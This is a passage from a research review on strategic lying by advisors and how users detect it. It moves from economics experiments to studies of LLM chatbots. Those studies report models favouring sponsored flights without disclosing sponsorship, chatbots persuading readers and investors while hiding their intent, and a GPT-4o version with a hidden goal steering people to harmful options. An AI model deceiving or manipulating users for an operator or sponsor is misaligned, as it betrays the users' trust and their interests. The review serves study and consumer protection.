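Ettinger and Jehiel's explanation is that most participants reasoned coarsely. A coarse user knows that human advisors lie half the time overall and assumes that the chance of a lie is one half in every period, whatever has happened before. Apart from this false assumption, the user correctly updates the probability that the advisor is a machine. Four true messages in a row would be unlikely from someone who lies at random, so the user becomes 80 percent sure the advisor is a machine. The user's estimate of the chance of a lie falls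 from 40 percent in the first period to 33, 25, 17 and then 10 percent in the fifth, when the real chance is above half.

In their model, a quarter of advisors and a quarter of users reason well, and the rest reason coarsely. Coarse advisors lie at random because they don't see how a lie affects later trust, while the others wait until the fifth period to lie. Together they would produce the waiting pattern in 27 percent of games. The researchers chose the share of one quarter to fit this result, so the match alone proves little. The same share also fits the 24 percent of users who became cautious, which is more persuasive.

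The model's predictions fail when the game ends after the fifth period. Hardly any advisors waited in that version, and Ettinger and Jehiel say they can't explain why. People may therefore use the tactic less readily than the standard version suggests.

Users learned from being betrayed, but this helped them only with later advisors. In the standard version, everyone played five games with changing partners. In the last two games, 30 percent of users who had already met an advisor that waited and then lied became cautious in the fifth period, compared with 3 percent of those who had not. In the version where users knew the advisors' goal, the shares over all games were 57 and 16 percent, and waiting before lying stopped being more profitable for advisors from the third game on. Knowing the goal made little difference at first, but it probably helped users understand a betrayal once they had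 experienced one.

### A good average at the wrong moment

A user who only averages past outcomes is even easier to exploit, because the average doesn't depend on how important the next decision is. Suppose a shopping assistant recommends one of two products every week. Choosing the right one saves 10 euros, except in every fifth week, when it saves 100 euros on a larger purchase. The user chooses correctly 70 percent of the time without help and initially expects the assistant to be right 75 percent of the time. After each recommendation the user follows, they update that estimate with a constant step of 0.2.

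The user has two options, following the advice and deciding alone, and chooses between them by the epsilon-greedy rule with ε = 0.1. As long as the assistant's estimated accuracy is above 70 percent, the user follows the advice in 95 percent of weeks. If the assistant lies only about the large purchases and the user happens to follow every time, the estimate develops like this:

| Week | At stake (euros) | Advice | Estimated accuracy afterwards |
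|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Right | 80% |
| 2 | 10 | Right | 84% |
| 3 | 10 | Right | 87% |
| 4 | 10 | Right | 90% |
| 5 | 100 | Wrong | 72% |
| 9 | 10 | Right | 88% |
| 10 | 100 | Wrong | 71% |

The estimate never falls below 70 percent, however long this continues. Over five weeks, following the advice saves 40 of the 140 euros at stake, while deciding alone would save 98 on average. Following the assistant therefore leaves the user 58 euros worse off on average, even though it is the better judge according to the user's own records.

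Random exploration offers little protection because the user is no more likely to explore when the stakes are high. A softmax user would follow the advice less consistently, but would be most likely to follow it in the fifth week, when the assistant lies.

Mell (2015) finds a similar cycle in a model where a long-lived player meets a series of short-lived players who choose by a simple adaptive rule. Under certain conditions, the long-lived player builds up its reputation when it is below a cut-off and exploits it when it is above, so the reputation oscillates around the cut-off.

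### Lies that no single outcome can expose

In the examples so far, users discover every lie as soon as they learn the outcome. *The Way People Lie in Markets* (Tergiman and Villeval, 2019) studies what happens when advisors can choose lies that are harder to detect.

In their experiment in Lyon, a project manager saw three cards, each with a 50 percent chance of showing a star, and told an investor how many stars there were. The investor decided whether to invest 100 tokens, and the computer then drew one of the three cards and showed it to both players. A star turned the investment into 300 tokens, and a blank card left 30. The manager earned 230 tokens if the investor invested and 30 otherwise, whatever the card showed.

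A manager who announces three stars is caught if the drawn card is blank, but no single card can expose a false announcement of two stars, because both a star and a blank are possible. In some groups, managers met a randomly chosen investor in each of 27 rounds. In others, pairs stayed together, so managers had a reputation to protect. The table shows how often managers who lied at least once told each kind of lie when they had the opportunity.

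| Lie | Chance of being caught | Changing partners | Same partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three stars announced, none present | 100% | 27.9% | 1.4% |
| Three announced, one present | 67% | 30.7% | 2.5% |
| Three announced, two present | 33% | 41.5% | 16.7% |
| One or two announced, fewer present | 0% | 52.1% | 46.7% |

Reputation nearly eliminated the most obvious lies but made no statistically significant difference to the deniable ones. The results were similar when two managers competed for each investor. Among managers who lied, 47 percent of those with a fixed partner told only deniable lies and announced three stars only when it was true, compared with 9 percent of those whose partners changed.

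The managers had good reason to avoid being caught lying. Investors with a fixed partner invested in only 16 percent of rounds that followed a detected lie, compared with 58 percent of other rounds. This punishment also reduced the investors' own earnings. Not investing earned 100 tokens, while investing in every round regardless of what the manager said would have earned 165 on average.

Investors could have detected deniable lies by looking at many rounds together. If a manager announces two stars whenever there are fewer than three, the drawn card shows a star after 43 percent of those announcements, compared with 67 percent for an honest manager. By the statistical standard used for the commuter, an investor would need about 25 such announcements to notice the difference, which is roughly the whole game. An investor could notice much sooner from how often the manager announces high numbers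 of stars. An honest manager announces at least two stars only half the time, and has a 3 percent chance of doing so in all of the first five announcements.

### Honest advisors who are afraid of looking biased

Judging advisors by such patterns can give honest advisors a reason to avoid messages that look bad. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) analyses a two-period game in which a good advisor wants exactly what the user wants and a biased one always pushes in the same direction. Both have imperfect information and want the user to listen to them in the second period.

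Suppose a shopping assistant's information is right 75 percent of the time, and a user thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the assistant is biased towards a sponsor. A good assistant reports its information honestly, and a biased one always recommends the sponsor's brand. After a recommendation of the sponsor's brand, the user's estimate of the probability that the assistant is good falls to 43 percent if the brand turns out to be the better buy, and to 20 percent if it doesn't. After a recommendation of the rival brand, the estimate rises to 100 percent, even if the advice was wrong.

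A good assistant whose goal is to be useful later therefore has a reason to recommend the rival brand even when its information favours the sponsor's. If good assistants do this often, recommending the sponsor's brand damages an assistant's reputation even more, and biased assistants avoid doing so too. Morris shows that when the second decision is important enough compared with the first, the advice in the first period contains no information.

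In this model, the user's scrutiny makes biased advisors more honest and helps the user identify them, but it can also make good advisors less honest. Any of these three effects can dominate. Good advisors are dishonest only when the decision matters relatively little, because they won't sacrifice an important one for their reputation.

The result depends on the user knowing which way a bad advisor is biased. In Sobel's model, an enemy might push the user either way, so honest advice never makes a friend look like an enemy. The problem is also less likely if a good advisor values telling the truth for its own sake. By that reasoning, software that reports its best estimate would avoid this problem, while software designed to keep the user's trust might not.

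### What the user can do, and what it costs

The simplest defence is to weight evidence by what was at stake. In the shopping example, the assistant's accuracy after five weeks is 80 percent if all weeks count equally, but 29 percent if each is weighted by the money involved. A user who weighted the weeks this way would stop following the advice, though only after the first expensive lie.

The drawback is that a few large decisions dominate the record. A common measure of how much information a weighted average contains is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 140² / 10,400, or about 1.9, so five weeks of experience provide less information than two equally weighted weeks would. An honest assistant that makes one mistake about a large purchase would look just as bad as the dishonest one. If the user then stops following it, the hot stove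 effect makes that misjudgment hard to correct.

A user can avoid the first damaging lie only by being cautious before there is any evidence of dishonesty. In the fifth period of Ettinger and Jehiel's game, a user who ignored the message and chose 0.5 would lose 125 points whether the message was true or false. A user who chose a value 0.285 away from the message would lose 41 points if it was true and 256 if it was false. Ignoring the message therefore loses 84 more points if it is true and 131 fewer if it is false, so it is worthwhile when the chance of a lie is above 39 percent.

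A user who controls the stakes can also trust the advisor with minor decisions first and larger ones later. This works only if an enemy is tempted to reveal itself on the small decisions. The following figures come from the two-period game with an 80 percent chance that the advisor is a friend. The total stake is always 6, and both sides know how the user has divided it between the periods.

| First stake | Second stake | User's expected total loss |
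|---|---|---|
| 6 | – | 0.96 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.64 |
| 2.4 | 3.6 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.80 |

Starting slightly smaller is best. Starting much smaller loses most of the benefit because every enemy waits for the second period.

Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, study stakes that rise gradually over many periods. In their model, the receiver of the information may be biased, not the advisor, but the problem of preventing early exploitation is similar. When the potential conflict of interest is large, stakes should rise over time so that the biased party always has enough to lose by exploiting the other's trust. The greater the conflict, the smaller the first stakes and the faster they grow. Both parties also prefer to spread the total stakes over as many periods as possible.

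Starting small means that the parties spend much of the relationship on unimportant decisions. The largest stakes come near the end, when few future interactions remain to keep the advisor honest. In the meantime, a user with a good advisor would miss out on its help with larger decisions. Starting small also requires decisions that the user can divide or postpone. An investor can begin with a small part of their savings, but someone choosing a surgeon for an urgent operation has no smaller decision to start with.

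## What users notice when a chatbot promotes a sponsor

A chatbot that carries advertising could become a self-interested advisor to millions of people at once. This would require an operator that wants the chatbot to favour sponsors and a language model that does so. Users can then protect themselves only if they notice the bias.

### Most models went along

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models as flight-booking assistants. Each model had information on two flights for the customer's route and date, one almost twice as expensive as the other. The more expensive flight was always on an airline that paid the booking company a commission. The instructions suggested prioritizing such airlines but didn't require it, so a model could recommend the cheaper flight without breaking a rule.

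Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In a second test, the customer asked for a particular flight on an airline that wasn't a sponsor, and every model sometimes brought up a more expensive sponsored flight, often without mentioning the sponsorship. The table shows five of the models. The ranges cover richer and poorer customers and different amounts of reasoning.

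| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Left out the sponsorship after bringing up a sponsored flight |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 95–100% |

Of these five models, the one that favoured the sponsor least often also mentioned sponsorship least often. Users therefore can't take silence about sponsors as a sign of neutral advice.

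Checking the facts wouldn't help much either. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, although they used another language model to check. The bias was in which flight the model recommended and how warmly it described that flight. When Grok 4.1 Fast brought up a sponsored flight, it described that flight more favourably than the requested one at least 93 percent of the time.

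When the researchers varied the commission between 1 and 20 percent of the ticket price, most models responded less consistently to the commission than to the customer's wealth. In the main test, models recommended the expensive option 64 percent of the time to customers who seemed well-off and 49 percent of the time to those who seemed poorer. A user who expects an advisor to push harder when it has more to gain might therefore find no difference between large and small commissions, even with a model that strongly favoured sponsors in general.

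Operators can't always get neutral advice by asking for it. When instructed to consider only the customer's interests, many models recommended the sponsored flight less, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90 percent of the time.

The most harmful scenario tested involved a user in serious financial trouble. The models had instructions to promote payday lenders only when the user would benefit. These lenders make short-term loans at very high cost. Nine of the ten models recommended such a lender at least 60 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did.

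These tests examined what models write. No customers took part, so the results don't show what people will buy. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and Wu and colleagues argue that each model needs its own test because models differ so much.

### What the operators promise

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026 (Shrivastava, 2026, *Google is now open to exploring inclusion of ads in Gemini app*). By 21 October, it was extending them to a total of 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns (Reuters, *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*). The ads appear only on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan.

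According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, ads are clearly labeled and do not influence the chatbot's answers. OpenAI originally planned to put them below the answer and keep them away from topics such as health and politics, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*.

Google runs ads in AI Mode, its conversational search. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reported on 29 October that Google was extending them to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions. Google promises to label the ads clearly. Its separate Gemini app still had no ads in the spring, though the company said it was open to them. Microsoft has run ads in its chatbot since 2023, according to *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026).

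If the operators keep these promises, the ads appear beside the advice and don't change it, but that may not last. In September, OpenAI began testing agents sponsored by businesses, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) quotes the company as exploring "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. An agent that a business pays for presumably promotes that business. The experiments below mostly test what would happen if advertising changed the advice.

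### Two thousand readers choose a book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one to receive after the study. Participants looked through a catalogue of 5,495 titles with either a search engine or a chatbot. The chatbot ran on one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly marked one book in five as sponsored in every set of results, so participants unaffected by promotion would choose a sponsored book 20 percent of the time.

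In two groups, one using search and the other using the chatbot, sponsored books came first in the results but had no other advantage. In the other three, the chatbot was told to persuade participants to choose sponsored books. One of these three groups also received a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels, while another used a chatbot that was told to hide its intent.

Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if the participant had noticed no bias.

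| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 402 | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 403 | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 404 | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with warning and labels | 400 | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades and hides its intent | 403 | 40.7% | 9.5% |

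Moving from search to chat made no clear difference by itself, since the gap between 22.4 and 26.8 percent could be due to chance. The share of sponsored choices more than doubled when the models were instructed to persuade, and the five models were about equally persuasive.

Only 22.3 percent of the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot said they had noticed any bias. Some of them might have said so about any system, because the scores imply that roughly one in ten participants in the two groups without persuasion also reported bias. Those participants mostly named the wrong books. But people who noticed the persuasive chatbot's bias could usually tell what it was promoting, and 80 percent of the books they named were sponsored.

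### Why labels did so little

The warning and labels lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points. Given the sample size, the true effect could range from a reduction of about 12 points to a slight increase, so the experiment doesn't show that labels are useless. The labelled and unlabelled groups also came from separate studies about two weeks apart.

The detection score is harder to explain, since it was only 35.1 percent even with the labels on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the way the chatbot argued. Alternatively, some participants may not have counted openly labelled advertising as bias when they answered the question.

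Users also can't tell from a label how the chatbot treats the other books. In the openly persuasive group, its descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average, and it attached caveats to the other books much more often. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot hedged more about the alternatives or described them only briefly. Extravagant praise did not predict their choices, perhaps because nearly every sponsored book got it. These are correlations, since the models chose their own tactics, but they suggest that users should pay equal attention to what a chatbot says about the products it recommends and the ones it doesn't.

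Hiding the intent to persuade made the chatbot less effective for the sponsor. Users chose sponsored books at a rate 41 percentage points above the 20 percent expected by chance when the chatbot was openly persuasive, and 21 points above it when the chatbot was subtle. Hiding the intent also lowered the share of users who noticed bias from 22.3 to 14.6 percent. The subtle chatbot's descriptions of sponsored books were still 29 words longer than those of other books.

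### How much participants cared about the book

Before learning what the study was about, participants could exchange their book for a dollar. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no clear differences between the groups. After the researchers explained the experiment and identified the sponsored books, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and by 1 point in the search group. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had genuinely convinced participants.

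Most participants in every group, however, preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue where the average price was $7.40. People with so little interest in the product lose little by accepting a suggestion. The sponsored books were also no worse than the others on average, because the researchers chose them at random. The experiment therefore shows how easily a chatbot can steer people between similar products, which is easier than getting them to accept one that is clearly worse for them.

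The question about keeping the book was also about a choice participants had already made. Someone can be happy with the book and still ignore the same chatbot next time, but the researchers did not test whether this happens.

Tang and Shin also found that users can overlook ad labels. They had 179 people do everyday tasks with an ordinary chatbot, one with hidden ads or one with labelled ads. They report that half of the participants shown labelled ads said they hadn't noticed any advertising language. Many participants preferred the chatbots with ads and found them friendlier, although the ads made answers 3 to 4 percent worse on many tasks.

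### A fund that is always worse

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) gave people a choice with a right answer. Participants first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same index and differed only in their fees. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9 percent of the final value, while the other charged 6 units and 3 percent.

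Someone who invested 100 units per period would effectively have (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.18 units invested in the first fund or (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.18 in the second, so the second fund is better whatever the index does. For someone who invested 45 units, the figures are 39.13 and 37.83, so the first fund is better. The second fund becomes the better choice above about 67 units.

A chatbot based on GPT-5 mini then promoted one of the two funds, chosen at random for each investor. In one version, the researchers presented it as a neutral AI advisor. In another, the chatbot came from the investor's bank, and investors knew that another participant, representing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. Other investors received advice from a participant instead of the chatbot, and that participant earned £2.50 if they chose the promoted fund. The table shows the share of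 investors who chose the better fund, which was 63.7 percent without advice.

| Advisor | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Paid participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Paid financial professional | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of good choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Across both chatbots and both kinds of advice, the benefit of good recommendations and the harm from bad ones almost cancelled out, and investors chose the better fund 63 percent of the time, about as often as without advice.

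Greubel and colleagues expected the bank's self-interest to make investors more sceptical, but found no sign of it. The data can't rule out that the bank version had a modest effect, making investors up to about 9 percentage points better at resisting bad advice. Investors also didn't know the size of the bonus or which fund would earn it, so they could not work out which recommendation to distrust.

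The chatbots had more influence than the paid participants, which agrees with Jones and colleagues' comparison of language models and people. Switching the promoted fund from the worse to the better one raised the share of good choices by 53 to 55 percentage points with a chatbot and by 31 points with a paid participant. The difference was 44 points for professionals, but only 200 investors received their advice. Most of this influence came from very short conversations, and investors most often sent only one message.

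The researchers also argue that good judgement offers limited protection. Among people who invested at least 67 units, 88 percent chose the better fund without advice, but only 48 percent did so when a chatbot promoted the worse one. However, the first figure may reflect a rule of thumb more than good judgement. Among people who invested less, 72 percent also chose the fund with the lower percentage fee, which was the wrong choice for them. Many investors in both groups may have just compared the percentages, and a chatbot could easily talk them out of a choice made that way.

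Investors also had little money at stake. With the experiment's returns and exchange rate, choosing the worse fund cost at most about 9 pence on average, out of typical earnings of £4.46. Real savers, who may lose thousands over a few decades, have more reason to check the advice. But the difference in fees between real funds can look just as small in any one year.

### Suspicion that nobody asked about

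In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the advisor an explicitly harmful goal. Their 233 participants read three invented problems, either about shopping, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or about emotions, such as a conflict with a friend. Each had one good solution and three harmful ones. A harmful shopping option might be a product that didn't exist or one with hidden subscription costs.

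Participants rated four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with GPT-4o. One version of the model tried to help. Another had a hidden goal, scored at 100 points for steering the participant to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two, and none for the good one. A third had the same goal and a list of manipulation techniques.

| | Helpful | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and techniques |
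|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Shopping: mentioned signs of a hidden motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotions: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotions: mentioned signs of a hidden motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for shopping, including 35.8 percent for the helpful version, but the difference between the helpful and manipulative versions is large in both sets of figures.

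The researchers did not ask about hidden motives, so participants who mentioned them did so unprompted. Others may have had doubts they didn't mention. Even so, between 76 and 87 percent of those who used a manipulative version described it as helpful.

In the shopping problems, the list of techniques didn't make the model more persuasive, but about twice as many people became suspicious. This may mean that the more elaborate manipulation was easier to spot, but the counts were probably only about 5 and 11 people, so the difference could be due to chance.

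All the choices were hypothetical judgments about what would suit an invented person, such as whether to buy a tracker or how to deal with a friend. Participants might have been more careful with their own money or friendships at stake, but they might also have been easier to manipulate if they had been upset about a problem of their own.

In the emotional problems, participants became somewhat more likely to switch to a harmful option from the first problem to the third. The trend was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and participants received no feedback on their earlier choices. If the trend is real, familiarity with the advisor made these users less careful.

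### Before the second conversation

These experiments on books, funds and invented problems all ended before anyone could learn from an outcome. The readers hadn't opened their books, and the investors chose a fund only once. The results therefore show what people notice in the advice itself, before they get the kind of feedback from which Jones and colleagues' participants learned to discount an advisor. Salvi and colleagues list their study's single session as a limitation. They suggest that repeated use could either build trust and strengthen the persuasion or make users sceptical, and they call for studies that follow users over time.

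Noticing rates from one session don't show how many users would notice the bias over repeated sessions. If each user had a 22.3 percent chance of noticing the openly persuasive chatbot's bias in every session, independently of earlier sessions, 92 percent would notice it at least once in ten sessions. For the subtle chatbot, the figure would be 79 percent. But if some people are alert to advertising and the rest never are, the share who notice the openly persuasive chatbot's bias could stay at 22 percent however often they return.

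If the chances of noticing are independent across sessions, subtlety may not benefit the sponsor. Assuming users who notice the promotion stop responding to it for good, the openly persuasive chatbot would produce an average of 1.85 extra sponsored choices per user over the whole relationship (0.412 / 0.223), and the subtle one 1.42 (0.207 / 0.146). Users take longer to notice the subtle chatbot's promotion, but it produces too few extra choices per session for its total to match. Any advantage to the sponsor would have to come from elsewhere, such as fewer complaints or less attention from regulators.

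Repetition also helps only if the recommendations form a visible pattern. Counting recommendations can expose an assistant that keeps favouring one sponsor, but a chatbot with thousands of advertisers can promote a different brand in every conversation. The sponsored books in Salvi and colleagues' experiment likewise had nothing in common except their sponsorship. Without labels, a user who counted brands would find nothing suspicious.

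Users might not notice the bias any sooner from outcomes. A reader who enjoys a sponsored book has no reason to suspect that the chatbot promoted it. In the investment task, the index rose by 30 percent or fell by 10 percent each period, so anyone who held only one fund would not notice a difference of 2 or 3 percent between the funds.

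## Disclosure and second opinions

A user can also learn about an advisor from sources other than their own interactions with it. An operator may disclose the advisor's interest, which changes the user's initial belief about the advisor. A second source of advice lets the user compare the two in every round, even when the user can't see the outcomes.

Suppose a disclosure raises the user's probability that the shopping assistant is biased towards a sponsor from 20 to 80 percent, which multiplies the odds by 16. Each recommendation of the sponsor's brand multiplies the odds by 1.8, so without the disclosure the user would have needed almost five such recommendations in a row to become as suspicious. The disclosure doesn't make the user learn faster from later recommendations, each of which still multiplies the odds by 1.8.

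Suppose the user also asks a second assistant that has no sponsor. It names the better brand in 90 percent of weeks, as an honest first assistant would, and the two make unrelated mistakes. If the first assistant is honest, the two disagree in 18 percent of weeks, and in those weeks the first names each brand equally often. Suppose instead that the first assistant is biased, and names the sponsor's brand every time it is better and 80 percent of the time when it isn't. The two then disagree in 42 percent of weeks, and the first names the sponsor's brand in 98 percent of those disagreements.

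The user can therefore wait for five disagreements, which takes about 12 weeks with the biased assistant. With an honest one, all five would favour the sponsor only 3 percent of the time. Unlike counting recommendations, this test doesn't require the user to know how often the sponsor's brand is the better buy. If that brand is better in 80 percent of weeks, the test takes about 22 weeks but is just as reliable.

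### The coin jars

Disclosure can also change the advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) paid people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar accurately. According to AcaWiki's page on the paper, the estimators saw the jar only from a distance, while their advisors saw it up close and suggested a value.

Decision Science News' *Honesty, No longer the best policy?* describes three versions of the experiment. In one, advisors earned more when the user's estimate was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimate was high, and users learned of this conflict in only one.

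Advisors with an undisclosed conflict suggested values that were too high, so users overestimated the jars' value. Advisors exaggerated much more when the conflict was disclosed. Users expected some exaggeration but badly underestimated it, so disclosure left them worse off. For example, if an advisor added 3 dollars without disclosure and 7 dollars with it, a user who deducted nothing before disclosure and 2 dollars after it would be off by 5 dollars instead of 3.

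Cain and colleagues give two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisors may feel morally licensed to push their own interest once the user has been warned, and they may inflate their advice to offset the discount they expect. Cain and colleagues examined both mechanisms again in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). A program has no conscience, so the first reason doesn't apply to it, but it could learn to offset a discount. If an operator tuned an advisor on simulated users, as Azaria and colleagues did, and those users discounted its advice by a fixed amount, the advisor would learn to exaggerate more.

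In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, the dissertation that grew out of this work, Cain explains why users correct too little. They have to guess how far a particular advisor will go for a particular reward. Much of the bias is unconscious, but users tend to picture deliberate corruption, so they expect too little bias from someone who seems honest. Many patients accept that gifts from drug companies could influence doctors but can't imagine them influencing their own doctor. Disclosure may even increase trust, because an advisor who admits to an interest seems open or well connected in the field.

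Users have trouble ignoring a number even when they want to. Cain cites an experiment in which people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treated the sum as a year, and then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. The meaningless sums strongly influenced their guesses. An advisor's inflated suggestion could raise a user's estimate in the same way.

### When advisors have ratings to protect

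Advisors in the coin-jar experiment had no future business to lose. Deck and Tracy (2021) added that risk in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*. Half of their 72 participants acted as advisors, and the experiment ran for 29 rounds. In each round, an advisor estimated the value of two jars for users, who could choose between two advisors. An advisor earned 75 cents for every user who chose them, and another 50 cents if that user then picked jar A.

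Users learned the value of the jar they picked and got an estimate of the other's value that could be off by up to 2 dollars. They then rated their advisor from one to five stars, and later users saw the average. An extra star over the competing advisor raised an advisor's chance of being chosen by about 32 percentage points, so advisors had a reason to look honest.

Without disclosure, advisors showed no bias. They valued the same jar 11 cents lower on average when it was jar A than when it was jar B, a difference that could easily be chance. When users knew about the 50-cent bonus, advisors valued a jar 52 cents higher when it was jar A. This bias is clearly significant in Deck and Tracy's simplest test, but only marginally significant (p = 0.099) when the analysis accounts for each advisor having made many estimates.

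A bias of 52 cents on jars worth almost 18 dollars is hard to notice. Even if advisors made no honest errors, a user would need about 30 rounds with the same advisor to detect it by the standard used for the commuter, because the figure for the other jar is noisy. Average ratings were almost the same with disclosure (3.40 stars) as without it (3.49).

Disclosure also made users more likely to pick the jar that paid the advisor, by about 10 percentage points for the same pair of estimates. The inflated estimates would have added roughly another 4 points. Deck and Tracy suggest that users didn't fully understand the conflict and perhaps wanted to help the advisor earn the bonus. Cain had described a similar pressure, in which rejecting advice can feel like refusing a favour once the advisor's interest is disclosed. It is unclear whether people would feel this pressure towards a chatbot's operator.

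These results come from only three sessions with disclosure and three without, and most of an advisor's income came from being chosen. Deck and Tracy caution that a larger conflict of interest might also have produced bias without disclosure, or made users warier when it was disclosed.

Disclosure may do more good by discouraging conflicts of interest than by warning users about them. In experiments reported by Carnegie Mellon University, advisors who had to disclose conflicts tended to avoid them when they had the choice. A disclosure rule might similarly discourage companies from selling sponsored recommendations, even if it does little for users of the companies that still sell them.

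### Users who discounted too much

Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, found the opposite mistake. Their 80 students played in four sessions, half as advisors and half as users, with a new partner every round. The advisor knew which of two projects would pay the user 10 dollars and which nothing. The user could take either project or an alternative that was worth a random amount up to 10 dollars and earned the advisor nothing.

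When advisors earned 8 dollars for either project, users accepted about 79 percent of recommendations. The researchers then paid advisors 10 dollars for project A and 5 dollars for project B, and users knew these amounts. The table shows behaviour in the last five of the ten rounds with unequal pay.

| Recommended project | Recommended when the other was better | Chance that the recommendation was right | Accepted by users |
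|---|---|---|---|
| A (advisor earns $10) | 41% | 68% | 45% |
| B (advisor earns $5) | 13% | 82% | 77% |

A recommendation of A was worth $6.80 on average, so a user who cared only about average earnings should have accepted it whenever the alternative was worth less, which was 68 percent of the time. Users accepted it only 45 percent of the time. Chung and Harbaugh suggest that people underestimate how much they can learn from a biased advisor, though risk aversion would also make users prefer the certain alternative.

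Users corrected in the right direction, becoming much more suspicious of A while accepting B about as often as before. This was easier than in the coin-jar experiment because users knew which recommendation paid more and by how much. The advisor could also only name A or B, and so couldn't inflate a recommendation to offset the user's discount. These differences may explain why users corrected too much in this experiment and too little in the coin-jar experiment, but neither experiment isolates their effects.

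In another set of rounds, each advisor was equally likely to have equal or unequal pay, and users couldn't tell which. Biased advisors now recommended A in 56 percent of the cases where B was better. Unbiased advisors recommended B in 51 percent of the cases where A was better, because B had become the less suspicious recommendation. Morris predicted this problem. Users didn't seem to anticipate it and accepted 72 percent of B recommendations, when 66 percent would have been best.

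Hidden incentives made both kinds of advisor less honest. But all participants went through the conditions in the same order, so biased advisors may have lied more partly because they had learned that lying benefited them.

### A chatbot whose instructions were on the screen

The clearest evidence that disclosure can work with AI comes from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They preregistered their design and analysis and ran the experiment with 1,500 British adults between 26 and 31 July 2026. Each participant rated their support for one of 60 policies, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for the policy, and then rated their support again.

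The chatbot ran on the language model GPT-5.6 Terra. Its instructions were to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. The three groups differed only in what they saw around the chat window:

- The control group (509 people) saw no disclosure.
- The label group (494 people) saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge, which explained that their conversation partner was a chatbot and not a person. A banner repeated this during the chat.
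- The intent group (497 people) saw the same card with an added warning: "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The card named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the one to hide its goal. The banner repeated that the chatbot's instructions were to change the user's opinion.

| Group | Average shift towards the policy, on a 100-point scale | Remembered the disclosure |
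|---|---|---|
| Control | 12.6 | – |
| AI label | 13.1 | 97.8% |
| AI label and intent | 6.3 | 79.1% |

The AI label made no meaningful difference. After adjusting for participants' initial views, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ruled out an effect of more than about 2 points in either direction. Disclosing the intent reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3).

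Participants who saw the intent disclosed were more aware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and argued against it more, both silently and in the chat. About 15.5 percent wrote an explicit disagreement such as "not convinced", compared with 7.1 percent of the control group. They didn't become noticeably angrier or cut the conversation short. But they rated the campaign's methods as less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it, so a campaign has a reason not to disclose its intent voluntarily.

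### Why stating the intent may have worked

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the AI label failed because it gave participants no new information. At least 98 percent of each group knew they had talked to a chatbot, and 29.5 percent of the control group remembered a label they had never seen.

The intent card succeeded, but sponsor labels on books had no clear effect, and investors followed a bank's chatbot as readily as a neutral one. The experiments differ in so many ways that any explanation is conjecture. The card may have worked because it told users which way the advice would lean. The bank's customers didn't know which fund earned the bonus. The sponsor labels identified the promoted books, but readers still had to work out that the chatbot was arguing for them.

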